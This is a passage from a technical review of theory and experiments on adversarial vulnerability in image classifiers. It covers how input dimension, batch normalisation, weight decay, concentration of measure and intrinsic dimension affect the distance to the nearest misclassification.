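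The theorem also does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, because they have no random weights. The researchers expect the argument to extend to them but did not prove it.

### How far away the nearest label change is

A perturbation can raise the loss without changing the label. To prove that the label changes, one must also show that the clean image's score is small enough for the perturbation to change it. Several papers have done this for random networks with a single output, whose sign is the label. They measure the perturbation's ℓ2 norm as a fraction of ‖x‖, the ℓ2 norm of the image.

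Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed image and most random weights, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, times a logarithmic factor, changes the label, where d is the input dimension. Their result assumes nothing about the images. They contrast it with geometric theorems, such as that of Shafahi and colleagues, in which every classifier is vulnerable because of how the data are spread. They consider it more interesting to explain errors on tasks that some robust classifier can solve, since people evidently solve such tasks.

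*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example for random networks with one hidden layer. If the image is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, a typical pixel value is about 1, and with high probability the network's output and the length of its gradient are both of constant size. In a linear network, the distance to the boundary is the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient, so it would also be constant. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes over such a distance. For example, the curvature is only about 1/√d when a smooth function replaces the ReLU. The result holds for smooth functions with hidden layers of any width below exponential in d, and for ReLU layers somewhat wider than d.

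Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. With probability at least 1 − δ (δ here is a chance of failure), the label changes within a relative distance of

c · √(log(1/δ) / d)

The constant c grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens for deeper networks. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes nearly the same output for every image, so adversarial examples become unlikely. For two-layer networks, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers activation functions beyond the ReLU and again finds a relative perturbation that shrinks to zero as d and the width grow.

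These are upper bounds on the distance to an error. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves a lower bound for random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The networks may include convolutions, pooling and the residual connections missing from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem. The nearest label change is usually at least about ‖x‖/√d away, apart from logarithmic factors, and the same fraction holds for every ℓp norm. In a direction chosen without looking at the network, the label usually stays the same for a fixed fraction of ‖x‖, which is √d times as far.

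| Theorem | Random networks covered | Distance to a label change, as a fraction of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | At most about 1/√d, times a logarithmic factor |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, width below exponential in d | At most a constant times 1/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, layers of comparable width | At most a constant times 1/√d |
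| De Palma and colleagues | Infinitely wide, many architectures | At least about 1/√d, divided by logarithmic factors |

Ignoring constants, the distance to the nearest error as a fraction of ‖x‖ is 1/√d, or 3.6% for an MNIST digit, 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an ImageNet crop. But ‖x‖ grows as √d, so the ℓ2 distance itself stays roughly constant as images grow. The typical change per pixel and the ℓ∞ budget an attacker needs both fall as 1/√d, and the mean squared error per pixel falls as 1/d. Larger images are therefore more fragile by these per-pixel measures but not by ℓ2 distance.

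The upper and lower bounds nearly settle the question for random networks, although the two bounds apply to different networks. Bubeck and colleagues left open the case of exponentially wide layers, and suspect that such networks behave like the infinitely wide ones in De Palma and colleagues' theorem. The lower bound in the table assumes that the number of positions in the last layer of image-like features is a fixed fraction of the number of input pixels. If a network instead shrinks its features to the same small grid whatever the input size, the guaranteed distance falls by a further factor of √d.

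The theorems also apply to very large networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires a minimum width for the narrowest layer. With one hidden layer and an ImageNet crop as input, this minimum is above 10^258, even if the formula's unspecified constant is as small as 1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether networks of practical size behave the same way. De Palma and colleagues tested random networks and found very good agreement with their predicted scaling from about d = 100 upwards.

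Nobody has proved the √d rate for trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks stay nearly linear after training. De Palma and colleagues have a partial result for a form of Bayesian training, but it assumes that a random network with the same architecture generated the true labels, which isn't the case for photographs.

The experiments in these papers suggest that training doesn't move the boundary very far. De Palma and colleagues found that the nearest errors were at almost the same distance for trained MNIST networks as for random ones, while training on CIFAR-10 reduced the distance roughly threefold. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling every image to an ℓ2 norm of 28. For most of 1,000 test digits, they found an error within a few units, compared with a ‖x‖/√d of 1. Every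 image had 784 pixels, so this experiment doesn't measure the rate of growth with d.

### Training on the enlarged photographs

In their main experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the input dimension d by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 pixels. Copying adjacent pixels in this way raised d from 3,072 to as much as 196,608, and √d from 55 to 443. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and regularisation strength. All the networks had eight convolutional layers, the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure. For the larger images, they spaced out each convolution's weights by a factor of two, four or eight so that the convolution covered a similar part of the picture.

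When images are enlarged by copying pixels, any increase in vulnerability must come from the network and its training. As in the linear case, some classifier at every size is as robust per pixel as the 32 × 32 network, because one could average each block of copies and feed the result to that network.

Ordinary training did not produce such a solution. On test images, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability to PGD grew with it. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes. The attack budget was 0.08% of the brightness range, about a fifth of one brightness level, so rounding would erase the perturbation when the image was saved in an ordinary file. The result is therefore better evidence of the networks' sensitivity than of practical attacks using image files.

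The networks also contained max-pooling and batch normalisation, which the theorem's assumptions don't include. This makes the match with √d more impressive, but the match could also have another cause, and batch normalisation later became the leading candidate.

As the budget for PGD adversarial training rose, gradient norms and vulnerability depended less and less on image size, until the dependence broke down. Accuracy began to fall only when the dependence had nearly gone, at a training budget of about a fortieth of a brightness level. Beyond that point, stronger regularisation reduced accuracy quickly, even though many of the remaining adversarial examples were still invisible. The curves of accuracy against vulnerability overlapped for the four image sizes. The paper concludes that PGD training in effect recovers the original 32 × 32 image.

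The gradients also differed between training and test images. After about 50 passes through the data, gradient norms on the training images were falling and no longer depended on image size, even without regularisation. On the test images they were still rising, and they scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to revert to its initial gradients away from the points it was trained on. Confidence could account for part of the gap. A trained network is nearly certain of its training images, which shrinks the loss gradient, and it is confidently wrong about some test images. But confidence alone wouldn't explain why the test gradients grow with d, since clean accuracy was the same at every size.

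When networks were trained on the 256 × 256 images with little or no regularisation, the test error kept falling throughout training, but the test loss rose sharply after about 50 passes through the training data, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave a more robust but slightly less accurate network.

Copied pixels contain no new information, so a repeat of the experiment used images with real detail. It used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, with similar classes merged into 12 groups, and smaller versions made by down-sampling. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before. But with PGD training, the full-size photographs now gave higher accuracy than the reduced copies at the same vulnerability. Adversarially trained networks can apparently make good use of the extra detail, which reducing the image first would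 discard. This is evidence against treating input dimension as a weakness in itself, at least when the additional pixels are informative and the training is strong enough to control the gradient.

### Batch normalisation and weight decay

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argued in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation had confounded the enlarged-image experiment, and that there is "no inherent relationship" between vulnerability and input dimension. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input using the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training images, which usually speeds up training. Thomas Tanay, a co-author, had also found almost no loss of per-pixel robustness in an earlier test of support vector machines on enlarged digits.

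Their evidence that batch normalisation harms robustness is strong. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, adding it to an eight-layer network raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but reduced accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. On ImageNet, they found that it lowered the top-five accuracy of four pretrained networks under attack by between 8.5 and 11 percentage points. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) traces the harm to the running averages that the layer collects during training and reuses afterwards, which no longer match the inputs once an attacker has shifted them.

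To test whether batch normalisation explains the effect of image size, Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56, 84 × 84 and 112 × 112 pixels by copying. They began with a linear model, which had no batch normalisation, and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.1. Its accuracy under attack was 53.9% on the original digits, about 18% at 56 × 56 and about 5% at 84 × 84. The loss under attack rose 2.4-fold, 4.2-fold and 6.0-fold at the three larger sizes, while √d rose 2-fold, 3-fold and 4-fold. The effect of image size was therefore fully present without batch normalisation, and a little stronger than predicted.

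They then added weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. With the right strength for each size, accuracy under attack returned to between 96% and 100% of its value on the original digits, and clean accuracy fell by about 1% at most.

Next, they trained a network with two hidden ReLU layers, with and without batch normalisation in one of them. For weight decay, they reused the strengths chosen for the linear model. Accuracy under an iterative attack with ε = 0.1 was as follows:

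| Digit size | d | Neither | Batch norm only | Weight decay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 × 84 | 7,056 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Without either technique, robustness still fell from 66.7% to 47.6% as the digits grew. Batch normalisation made the network far more vulnerable at every size but had little effect on how much vulnerability increased with size. Between the smallest and largest digits, the loss under attack rose 2.15-fold without it and about 2.3-fold with it. Weight decay did change the trend, making the results nearly flat between the two larger sizes, with or without batch normalisation.

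However, Galloway and colleagues published no result for 28 × 28 digits with weight decay, so they based their claim that the effect vanishes on comparing regularised networks for large digits with an unregularised one for small digits. A regularised network for the small digits might well do better than 66.7%. Comparing the two larger sizes is fairer, since both used regularised networks, but d differs between them by a factor of only 2.25.

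The weight decay also increased with image size, from 0.01 for the 56 × 56 digits to 0.0225 for 84 × 84 and 0.05 for 112 × 112. This is nearly proportional to d, which would give 0.04 for the largest size. A linear model needs this scaling because dividing each weight among its b² copies, which preserves the model's robustness per pixel, reduces the sum of the squared weights by a factor of b², and with it the influence of a fixed-strength penalty. Multiplying the penalty's strength by b², the factor by which d has grown, compensates for this. Weight decay also removes weight patterns that cancel out over the copied pixels, which training would otherwise leave unchanged.

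Input dimension therefore still matters, because the engineer has to strengthen the penalty as images grow. If the penalty stays the same, or there is none, vulnerability rises with d. This is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger regularisation weakens the effect, although they used adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues showed that a method that needs less computation can also work, at least on MNIST.

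Their results do not contradict the √d theorem, which describes networks before training and does not assume batch normalisation. They do count against applying it to all trained networks, and limit it to those with weak regularisation. Whether batch normalisation confounded the original experiment remains untested, because Galloway and colleagues did not retrain the convolutional networks for enlarged CIFAR-10 images without batch normalisation. It is also unclear whether weight decay would work as well in those networks. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in the layer before it, and those networks had it after every convolution, whereas the MNIST network had it in only one layer.

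## Classes spread over a sphere or cube, and enlarged MNIST digits

The √d theorems for random networks concern one family of classifiers. Other researchers have looked for limits that hold for every classifier, derived from how images are spread through d-dimensional space. If such a limit applied to real photographs, no training method could avoid it. Most of the proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

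### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*) introduces a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a random point is on. Both spheres are centred on the origin, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. With d = 500, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

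They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so its true label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

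Errors can therefore be too rare to turn up in 20 million samples and still lie close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues explained how with a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d·z_d² = 1

Here the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside this range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number). A random point is spread across all the coordinates, so its score depends mainly on the average coefficient, which was within the range. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients. With more dimensions, individual coefficients can be wrong more freely without pushing the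 average out of the range.

With unlimited training data, this network reached a perfect solution. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which such rare errors hardly affect.

They also proved that on this task, any classifier with a modest error rate has errors close to most points. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

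Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ left in its tail. For an error rate of 1% this number is 2.33, so the limit is 0.083 at d = 784, 0.042 at d = 3,072 and 0.006 at d = 150,528. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. The 60 networks they trained, of three designs and with training sets of very different sizes, all came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

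The inner sphere has radius 1 for every d, so these distances are fractions of the input's ℓ2 norm. They shrink as 1/√d, like the relative distances for random networks.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors on the sphere, and a classifier for this task need not make any. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, pointed out that a classifier can compare the input's norm with a threshold. With the threshold at 1.15, an attacker has to move a point off its sphere by 0.15 to change its label. The nearby errors on the spheres therefore come from the trained networks, and given the theorem, the question becomes why training leaves any errors.

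MNIST's geometry does much less than a sphere's to force a classifier's errors close to the data. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues found a flat boundary that has 1% of the digits on one side and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. A classifier that erred only beyond that boundary would have a 1% error rate, and its errors would be that far from a digit on average. But an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

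### Isoperimetry, and the limit for classes on a sphere

These proofs rely on the isoperimetric inequality. According to its classical form, a sphere has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. The proofs use a version about the ε-expansion of a set, which is all the points within a distance ε of the set. If a set covers at least half of a sphere, its ε-expansion covers at least as much of the sphere as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere.

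A half-sphere's expansion grows quickly when d is large. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d, or 0.036 at d = 784. Take the half-sphere where the first coordinate is negative. Nearly all the remaining points have a first coordinate of at most a few times 0.036, so they lie in a narrow band just across the equator. A step of length ε from the half-sphere reaches all but a fraction

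√(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere, at most. This distance runs along the surface. The straight-line ℓ2 distance is slightly shorter, so the result holds for that too.

Shafahi and colleagues derived from this a limit that applies even to classifiers with no errors. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of that class anywhere, relative to an even spread, so that V = 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and V = 2 for one spread evenly over half of it. The proof has four steps:

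1. The points with any other label cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of them cover all but a fraction √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).
3. An image is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no point within ε has another label. All the safe images must therefore lie in that small remaining fraction.
4. The density of the class is at most V there, so a random image from the class is safe with a probability of at most V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

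For V = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 1.25% of the class is safe at d = 784, and at most one image in 7.4 million at d = 3,072. (Two classes that both covered the whole sphere evenly would be impossible to tell apart, and the theorem counts misclassified images as unsafe. If each class fills its own half, V = 2 and the safe shares double, which changes little.)

The proof depends on the density of the class, but not on the shape of the boundary or the training method. A class spread evenly over 1% of the sphere has V = 100. At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the upper limit on the safe share is then 125%, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 100%.

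### The limit for classes in a cube

Pixel values between 0 and 1 place an image inside a d-dimensional cube instead of on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube, but the formula in its statement contains an error in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it from the proof. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, a random image from a class that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube is misclassified or has an adversarial example with a probability of at least

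1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U_c is the peak density of the class, equal to 1 for a class spread evenly over the cube. The published version had 2π in place of π in the exponent, which made the guarantee look stronger.

With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any input dimension. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the pixels, changes each value by nine brightness levels on an MNIST digit, between four and five on a CIFAR-10 image, and two-thirds of a level on an ImageNet crop. If the peak density stayed the same as images grew, the per-pixel change needed for an attack would fall toward zero.

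But real classes become denser in this sense as d grows. Suppose that every pixel of a class used only half of its range. The class would occupy 1/2^d of the cube, so its peak density would be at least 2^d, which is about 10^236 for MNIST. The bound would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 13, a change of nearly half the brightness range at every pixel. The change needed per pixel would be almost the same at any other image size, because the growth in U_c cancels the effect of d.

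More generally, if a class occupies a share exp(−λd) of the d-dimensional cube, the theorem gives a useful bound only when the per-pixel error exceeds roughly λ/π. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated λ for photographs at several resolutions. With their values, the theorem gives no useful bound for perturbations of the size that fools networks in practice.

If the images of a class lie on a curved surface inside the cube, they have no volume and U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggested giving such a class some volume by adding a little random noise to every pixel before applying the theorem. This seems unlikely to make the bound useful, because noise of up to 0.1 in either direction still confines the copies of any one image to a fifth of the range at each pixel. The density therefore stays enormous unless the noisy copies of very many images overlap.

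The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets, where it gives the same formula even though only values of ε well below 1 are of interest. Shafahi and colleagues noted that some sets do expand this slowly. For example, if a classifier labels images by whether one particular pixel is darker than mid-grey, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can change the label of only a fifth of the images in an evenly spread class, for any d.

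### Other limits that hold for every classifier

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator makes images from random Gaussian vectors. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn explain that concentration applies to these vectors, so a change of constant size to the vector can change any classifier's label. If the generator magnifies changes by a factor of at most L, the image changes by at most a constant times L. They suspect that L would have to be very large for a generator of realistic images, since people classify images robustly. The theorem would then allow errors to be far from the original image.

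Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result of Gilmer and colleagues from a sphere to any distribution of images that shows concentration of measure. If a classifier misclassifies a share α of the images, where α is above zero, its error rate under attack is at least the smallest share that a set of size α can cover once expanded by distance ε. Applying the theorem requires knowing how fast sets grow under this expansion in the data at hand. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, cite Dohmatob (2019) for a further extension to distributions over more general curved surfaces.

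Dai and Gifford avoided assumptions about the data by counting all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. They proved that if a class contains no more than half of these images, an attacker can change the label of more than 99% of the images in the class by altering at most about 2 + 1.63√d of each image's d pixel values. For an ImageNet crop, that is about 630 of the 150,528 values. No general limit can be lower by more than a constant factor, because a classifier that adds up all the values and compares the total with half of its maximum comes that close to this one.

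The attacker may change each of those values by any amount, so the changes are often visible. Dai and Gifford also apply the theorem to human vision. If a person labelled every possible image and left the static unlabelled, altering a few hundred values would turn nearly all of the labelled images into unlabelled ones. But the theorem gives every possible image the same weight, and barely recognisable images presumably far outnumber clear photographs, so this could be true even if most clear photographs were not vulnerable. Because the limit applies to people as well as networks, it also cannot explain why networks are so much easier to fool.

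### Digits enlarged by copying pixels

To test whether dimension affects the limits on robustness, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b × b block. With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were far more vulnerable, even when perturbations were measured by ℓ2 distance. Robustness therefore fell faster than the √d rate predicts, since that rate leaves the ℓ2 distance unchanged. The networks differed only in their fully connected layer, so each convolution covered a smaller part of an enlarged digit. This may have contributed to the vulnerability, though nobody tested it.

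Enlarging the digits does not reduce the best attainable robustness. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of the images in a class have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. A theorem states that, for every classifier of digits enlarged by a factor of b on each side, at least the same share have one within bε. The converse also holds. The proof builds a classifier for one size from a classifier for the other.

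*From large to small.* Any classifier for enlarged digits can also classify small digits if we enlarge them first. By assumption, perturbations of size ε fool this combined classifier on at least a share p of the class. Enlarging a perturbation multiplies its ℓ2 norm by b, so for each of these digits, the enlarged perturbation has size bε and fools the large-digit classifier.

Any small-digit classifier can classify enlarged digits if each b × b block of pixels is first averaged into one pixel. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so averaging divides the perturbation's sum of squares by at least b², and a perturbation of size bε shrinks to ε or less. If b = 2 and an attacker changes a single pixel by 0.2, the block's average changes by 0.05, which is below the bound of 0.1. So if perturbations of size bε fool every large-digit classifier on a share p of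 the class, perturbations of at most ε fool every small-digit classifier on the same share.

The attainable ℓ2 distance therefore grows exactly b-fold, and the per-pixel error stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues add that the argument works for any image dataset and any ℓp norm. So the decline under ordinary training was a failure of the training, as in the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment.

With adversarial training, the results matched the theorem. On a graph of the attack's success against the ℓ2 budget, the curve for 56 × 56 digits was twice as wide as the curve for 28 × 28 digits and half as wide as the curve for 112 × 112 digits. Each network abruptly became vulnerable as the budget passed a threshold, which the cube theorem also predicts. Shafahi and colleagues took these patterns as a sign that the networks were close to the fundamental limit.

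However, the doubling is weak evidence for that, because any network that in effect averages each block will show it, however good the underlying small-digit classifier is. The doubling does show that the network learned to handle the copied pixels properly through adversarial training.

CIFAR-10 was much more vulnerable than the 56 × 56 digits, although d is nearly the same for both. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of CIFAR-10's images. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in a photograph than in a digit, so the classes should be more spread out and have a lower peak density U_c, which strengthens the bound. They concluded that complexity explains the differences between datasets better than dimension does. This is plausible, but they did not measure U_c for either dataset, and the comparison cannot separate complexity from other differences, such as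 how far apart the classes are.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged-digit experiment too simple to be conclusive. The theorem does not apply to images whose extra pixels add detail.

### Measuring concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

Whether concentration limits the robustness of real classifiers depends on how fast a set's share of the data grows as the set expands. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated this from samples. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images but whose ε-expansion (all points within distance ε of the region) contains as few as possible. If a classifier made its errors exactly in that region, its error rate under attacks of size up to ε would be the share of images in the expansion.

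Searching all regions is infeasible, and a very flexible search would overfit the sample. For ℓ∞ budgets, they therefore grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a d-dimensional box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For ℓ2 budgets, they built the error region from balls. They proved that both estimates converge to the true value as the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together.

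| Data and budget | Network's error rate, clean | Network's error rate, attacked | Images in the region found | Images in its expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The networks attacked under ℓ∞ budgets come from Mądry and colleagues. The other network comes from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2019), *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*.

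The network was already near the estimated limit on MNIST under the ℓ∞ budget, but far from it in the other two cases. On CIFAR-10, its error rate under attack was 53%, while concentration would force a rate of at most about 29%, including 14 points of errors on clean images. A better search for error regions could only lower the estimate, so concentration may explain even less. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the only cause of vulnerability, but cautioned that finding a classifier whose errors fall in such a region might be very hard or impossible.

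Later progress supports them. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* misclassifies 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% under attack at the same budget. Mahloujifar and colleagues had also found a region that holds 5.9% of the images and expands to 18.1%. Better training on images of the same size has thus shrunk the gap between the trained networks and the estimated limit from about 24 percentage points to about seven.

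Prescott and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated concentration by searching among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat cut. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that their estimates were more accurate and strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability. It also argues that labels are essential to understanding the limit. Concentration estimates ignore the labels, so the region they find may consist of images that no sensible classifier would get wrong.

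These studies measured each dataset at a single image size. They show that concentration is a weak constraint at d = 784 and d = 3,072, but they do not show whether it becomes stronger when the same images have more pixels.

### Localised classes

Pal and colleagues asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer concerns localised classes. A class is localised if nearly all of its images fit into a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−εd). (They call such classes "concentrated", which invites confusion, because concentration of measure is strongest for data that are evenly spread out.)

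They scaled all images to lie in a ball of radius 1 and considered a classifier whose error rate under ℓ2 attacks of size ε is at most δ. At least one class must then be localised, meaning that at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images lie in the small region. If all K classes are equally common, every class must be localised, with at least a fraction 1 − Kδ of its images in such a region.

To see why, let A be the region that the classifier labels as class k, and S the part of A that lies more than ε from any other label. Only images in S are safe. Since everything within ε of S belongs to A, a classical result called the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives

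vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ vol(S)^(1/d) + ε · vol(B)^(1/d)

where B is the ball of radius 1. The region A lies inside B, so vol(S) is at most (1 − ε)^d · vol(A), which is less than exp(−εd) · vol(A). With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, the safe part is at most about 10⁻³⁶ of the region's volume. A class with even 1% of its images spread evenly over the rest of the region would have that 1% at risk. Robustness therefore requires the images to crowd into a minute part of the space, and a smaller share of it as d grows.

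Pal and colleagues infer that natural image classes are probably localised, since people classify them robustly. If so, human vision does not contradict the theorems about spheres and cubes, which assume classes that are not too dense.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated, meaning that an image from one class falls within 2ε of another class's region with probability at most γ. If each region contains at least a 1 − δ share of its class, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks of size ε. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of class k's region. These enlarged regions don't overlap where the original regions are more than 2ε apart, and resolving the remaining overlaps adds at most γ to the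 error rate.

They illustrated this with two classes on a sphere. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the density has no upper limit, the sphere theorem gives no guarantee that attacks succeed. A flat cut between the classes is robust for any d. Every distance from P between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely in the dense class, so an attack of size 0.01 succeeds on only a tenth of it. For an evenly spread class at d = 150,528, the sphere theorem would guarantee success on more than 99.9%.

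Checking whether real photographs meet the separation condition is generally intractable, according to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Even where a robust classifier exists, the proof gives no practical way to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which a simple linear classifier is easy to learn and relatively few examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier. Yet they proved that no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for this task if it uses the data only through statistical averages, as gradient descent and most other training methods do.

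## Data that vary in few of the available dimensions

Image classes may be localised because their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the images vary, is far below the input dimension d. The gap is clearest in enlarged images. Copying each MNIST pixel into a 2 × 2 block raises d from 784 to 3,136, but the four copies are always equal, so the digits still lie in a 784-dimensional linear subspace. The other 2,352 directions are patterns in which the copies within a block differ while their average stays the same, and no training image contains such a pattern. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256 pixels leaves 193,536 of the 196,608 directions unused.

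Ordinary images also vary little in most directions. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension, and got 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. Which dataset has the higher estimate depends on the method. One method compares each image's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In a set with k dimensions, the second distance is more than twice the first for a fraction 2^(−k) of the images, which is a quarter when k = 2 and about one in a million when k = 20.

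These estimates allow the data to lie on a curved surface, but a flat subspace needs more dimensions to contain nearly all the variation. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) needed 86 directions to capture 90% of the variance of MNIST and 153 to capture 95%. For CIFAR-10 they needed 98 and 216. Even the 95% figures are a small part of the input dimension d.

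### Why training leaves the unused directions alone

A neuron in the first layer of a network receives the weighted sum w·x, and the loss depends on the neuron's weights only through that sum. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is r·x, where r is the rate at which the loss changes with the sum. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of a training image to the weights. Let v be a pattern orthogonal to every training image, so that v·x = 0. With a learning rate of η, one step gives

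v·w(t+1) = v·w(t) − η·r·(v·x) = v·w(t)

The component of the weights along v keeps its random initial value. This component doesn't affect how clean images are classified, but an attacker can exploit it by perturbing images along v, as with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries.

Weight decay removes the leftover component. The penalty, of strength λ, shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, and along v the training images never push back. After T steps,

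v·w(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T · v·w(0)

In the smallest example, each image has two pixels and the second copies the first, so every image is (x, x). Images with positive x get one label and those with negative x get the other. A linear classifier starts with random weights 0.9 and −0.7. Its score on a training image is (w₁ + w₂)·x, so training always changes both weights by the same amount. Suppose it adds 0.4 to each, giving 1.3 and −0.3. The image (1, 1) then scores 1, on the correct side of zero.

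An attacker can bring the score to zero without changing the average of the two pixels by lowering the first by 0.625 and raising the second by 0.625, since 1.3 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 1.625 = 0. A classifier with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives every training image the same score, but the attacker would have to lower both pixels by 1. The vulnerability comes from the difference between the weights, which was 1.6 before training and did not change. With ηλ = 0.001, weight decay would reduce the difference to 0.011 in 5,000 steps. If the training images keep the sum of the weights near 1, the weights end up close to 0.505 and 0.495.

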